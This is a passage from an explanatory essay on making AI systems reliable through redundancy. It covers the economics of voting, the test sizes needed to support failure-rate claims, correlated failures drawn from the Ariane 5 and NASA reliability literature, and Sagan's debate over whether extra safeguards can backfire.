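Even if the gain quadruples, voting is worth only about a fifth as much as before. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* similarly finds that adding agents tends to help less once a single agent does well.

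However, a more reliable model may lead the company to automate work in which a failure costs $100. Voting would then save money in all three of next year's cases, about $0.15 per task even when the gain shrinks to 1.5. Hatton's emphasis on costly failures is therefore sounder than the claim that the gain always grows.

A company can decide whether to build a voting system now by working out how soon it would pay for itself. If the system costs $5,000 to build and saves $0.13 per task, it breaks even after about 38,000 tasks. A company with 10,000 tasks a month reaches that point in four months, so the investment makes sense even if a new model makes voting useless after six. With 3,000 tasks a month, breaking even takes more than a year, and the decision depends on a future gain that nobody can predict well. That company should probably wait for the next model or start with a design it can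 cheaply abandon.

If strong models from different companies increasingly give the same wrong answers, a long contract with a second or third provider is risky. Repeated runs of one model need no such contract, and their errors may continue to vary on long, hard tasks. It is safer to spend on things that remain useful after a model upgrade, such as a set of graded tasks and a setting that controls the number of runs.

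## Test the combined system before relying on it

A set of graded tasks can also show whether a finished system is as reliable as its designer calculated. Designers usually calculate reliability from the failure rates of the parts and an assumption about how often the parts fail together. Testing the complete system avoids that assumption, but the rarer its failures are supposed to be, the more tasks the test needs.

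### How many tasks a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of tasks, independently from one task to the next. It gets through n test tasks without a failure with probability (1−p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the test must be long enough that a system failing at rate p would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run. This gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1−p) ≈ 3/p.

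For a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 tasks, n is about 30,000, the same number as for joint failures.

A good system can fail this test through bad luck. One that fails once in 100,000 tasks is ten times better than the claim requires, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tasks. A longer test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a good system.

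| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance that a system failing once in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 92% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 99% |

The tester has to choose a row in advance, because starting with 30,000 tasks and moving down a row after each failure gives a bad system several chances to pass.

Grading is often the main expense. Running 30,000 tasks at $0.03 each costs $900, but paying someone $30 an hour to grade each output for two minutes costs $30,000. A language model could grade them for much less, but the test results would leave out any failures it missed.

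### Why multiplying the rates is not enough

Multiplying two components' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail together only if their failures are independent. Suppose a system fails only when both components fail, and each component passes 300 tests. Each probably fails less than 1% of the time, so multiplying the rates would put the system's failure rate below one in 10,000. This calculation relies on 600 component tests, whereas supporting the same claim by testing the combined system would take about 30,000.

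But the multiplication assumes that the components fail independently, and testing them separately provides no evidence of that. Suppose both fail on the same one task in 1,000 and on no others. The system then fails ten times as often as the designer claims, yet each component has a 74% chance of passing all 300 of its tests.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give an example with three programs that vote once a second. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the vote has about a one in 93 million chance of going wrong in an hour. If the failures are not independent, the same failure rates allow an hourly chance anywhere from zero to about 1%.

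### Rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, were mainly concerned with software that can have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would average about ten billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Separately written versions don't avoid the problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the versions for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions failed independently, their estimate of the system's failure rate would be about 300 times too low.

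Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead us to expect. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Likewise, a system that has completed 30,000 tasks without failing has an even chance of completing the next 30,000 without failing, but we can be 95% confident only about the next 1,600 or so.

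Longer debugging doesn't close the gap, because later repairs help less. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated time between failures rose almost fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but total testing time rose about twelvefold. A developer's good record is also limited evidence. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier uses and we have no other information, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes, the next attempt still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

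#### What this means for AI

Many AI systems are easier to test than flight software, because they work on separate tasks and many copies can run at once. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million would take three million tasks without a failure, which would cost $90,000 at $0.03 per task. A large company could afford that if a program did the grading. Supporting a claim of one in a billion would cost $90 million, and the result could still be wrong if the sample missed a small group of real tasks.

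A buyer should not accept a failure rate of one in a billion on the basis of tests. A single model's figure would be extrapolated from far fewer tasks, while a redundant system's would usually come from multiplying the higher failure rates of its parts.

A proof can sometimes support a stronger claim than testing can. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no examples yet. The verified proof checkers of 2026 are probably examples, but few AI tasks have requirements as exact as theirs.

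It is often more practical to design the system so that it doesn't need such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reduction in risk has to come from other safeguards. Littlewood and colleagues report that the original limit at Sizewell B was one failure in 10,000 demands, and that the regulator accepted one in 1,000 after a study found that the risk would still be tolerable. A company can also make a higher failure rate tolerable by limiting the harm from each failure. If an agent can't refund more than $50, one wrong refund in 10,000 tasks costs at most half a cent per task on average.

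### Ariane 5

The first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, ended about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The rocket had two units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the backup shut down one 72-millisecond data cycle before the active unit, for the same reason.

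The software had tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a 16-bit format, which can't hold values above 32,767. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, whose horizontal speed early in flight was much lower. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed the three values either had physical limits or would stay well within range.

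The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, it had let operators restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they had done once, in 1989.

When the error occurred, each unit shut down, as its specification required. That is sensible if the hardware is broken and a working backup is available, but here both units' hardware was working. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course, broke up and self-destructed.

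A ground test that fed the unit simulated acceleration signals for Ariane 5's planned flight would have exposed the fault. The engineers had simulated complete flights many times, some with equipment failures, but they used software in place of the two real units. The inquiry board thought it risky to assume the unit would work because it had been tested alone or used on Ariane 4. It recommended testing the complete system with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible.

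An AI system can have the same weakness if it responds to a failed model call by sending the same prompt to another copy of the model. This helps if a server has crashed, but probably not if something in the prompt caused the failure.

### A test procedure

A good first test is to run the whole system on a fresh sample of real tasks, with the same models, prompts, tools and permissions it will have in use. An agent that changes records can work on a copy of the database. The conditions should match because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, testers can't calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another.

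The next step is to measure each later layer on the cases that the earlier layers got wrong. If a worker fails on 1% of tasks and a checker misses 1% of those failures, bad outputs get through on one task in 10,000. Showing that the checker's miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 of the worker's own failures, and the worker has to complete about 30,000 tasks to produce them. Testing the layers this way shows which one to improve, but it takes as many tasks as testing the whole system unless the company already has a collection of real failures.

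Testers can insert known faults to check parts that rarely have to act. They can make one component return a wrong answer, give two voters the same wrong answer, or cut off a provider, and see whether the system responds as intended. Brooker (2019), a software engineer, warns that a backup may not cope with the full load when it takes over. A standby database, for example, may run slowly because its caches (stores of recently used data) start empty. Likewise, a review team that normally handles 700 of 10,000 daily tasks can't take on all 10,000 when a provider goes down.

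Testing with inserted faults covers only the faults someone has thought of. In 2008, an electrical fault damaged CERN's Large Hadron Collider and released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the helium flow was well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis.

Testing can reveal more failures if the hardest inputs are tested more heavily than they occur in practice, with the result then corrected for this. Suppose hard tasks make up 2% of the work, and the tester runs 5,000 hard tasks and 5,000 easy ones. The system fails on ten of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones. The estimated failure rate is 2% of 10/5,000, or one in 25,000. Without the correction, it would seem to be one in 1,000. A random sample of 10,000 tasks would probably have contained no failures, leaving the designer with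 nothing to fix.

But this doesn't reduce the testing needed to support a claim about the overall rate. Even if the system has no failures on 5,000 easy tasks, its failure rate on such tasks could be as high as 0.06%, fifteen times the overall estimate.

A company should repeat the test whenever a model, prompt or provider changes. It can't run a 30,000-task test every week, but 300 tasks give it a 95% chance of noticing that the failure rate has risen to 1%. Tasks that the system failed in the past are useful for these quick checks, but they shouldn't count towards the measured failure rate because the designers have already fixed the system to handle them.

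### When extra safeguards add risk

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. He identified three ways extra safeguards can backfire.

An added component can cause a failure that defeats all the others. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2007) explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. Suppose a plane can fly on any one engine, and that on each flight an engine has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping and a one in ten million chance of catching fire and destroying the plane. With two engines, about 12 planes are lost in ten million flights. A third engine reduces this to about three, but a fourth raises it to four, because the risk of all the engines stopping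 is already almost zero and the extra engine adds another possible fire.

A part added for safety can itself cause an accident, as happened at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966 (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). A metal plate that the builders had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Similarly, each new guard hired to protect a nuclear site could be working for the attackers. In an AI system, a checker that can only accept or reject outputs adds little risk of this kind, but one with permission to correct the database could damage it.

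People may also take less care when they know someone else is checking, which Sagan called social shirking. In April 1994, two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. The second pilot was supposed to check the identification, but he didn't positively identify the helicopters and raised no objection.

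The third danger is that people take greater risks because they trust the safeguard. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how NASA engineers used putty as an extra sealant when the rubber O-rings in the space shuttle's booster rockets caused problems. The shuttle kept returning, so their fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. In January 1986, managers launched Challenger in cold weather despite engineers' warnings, and all seven crew members died. The putty was only part of the reason for NASA's confidence, but the case shows how a partial fix can make a known fault seem acceptable.

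A company could make a similar mistake after adding a checker to an agent that issues refunds. If the checker makes wrong refunds ten times rarer and the company then raises the refund limit from $50 to $5,000, the maximum expected loss per task rises tenfold.

#### Replies to Sagan

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought Sagan had overemphasised the dangers of redundancy, and distinguished between failures that spread from one component to others and failures that share an external cause. Extra components add sources of the first kind, but not usually of the second. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) describes a DC-10 airliner that lost all three hydraulic lines together. A fourth line in the same place might not have helped, but it would hardly have made the accident more likely.

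The most detailed reply is *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), by Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard University. Bunn agreed that guards affect each other's performance but pointed out that nobody had published data on how much. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with versions in which each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard is effective.

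| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% |

Under Sagan's assumption, six guards are useless. Bunn found multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, so their managers evidently don't expect effectiveness to collapse. Bunn also argued that a larger force can make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to win are less likely to run away, and a site with enough guards can require two people for any critical task, which protects against a traitor.

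Ghaffarzadegan's simulation partly supports Sagan. Recruiting more guards backfired when it let in more infiltrators, and shirking made this worse. Riskier operation alone didn't make recruiting more guards backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. These results depend on the model's assumptions, so they show that Sagan's mechanisms are possible but not how strong they are.

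Bunn suggested measuring the effect. American nuclear sites already hold exercises in which mock attackers try to get past the guards, and these could show how performance changes with the number of guards. A company can run a similar test on the people who review its AI system's work. It could plant 200 errors in a set of outputs, label half the outputs as already checked by a model, and compare how many errors the reviewers find in each half. If they miss 10% of the errors in unlabelled outputs but 40% in labelled ones, the label has made them four times as likely to miss an error. Hiding the model's result until they have finished would then probably help more than adding another checker.
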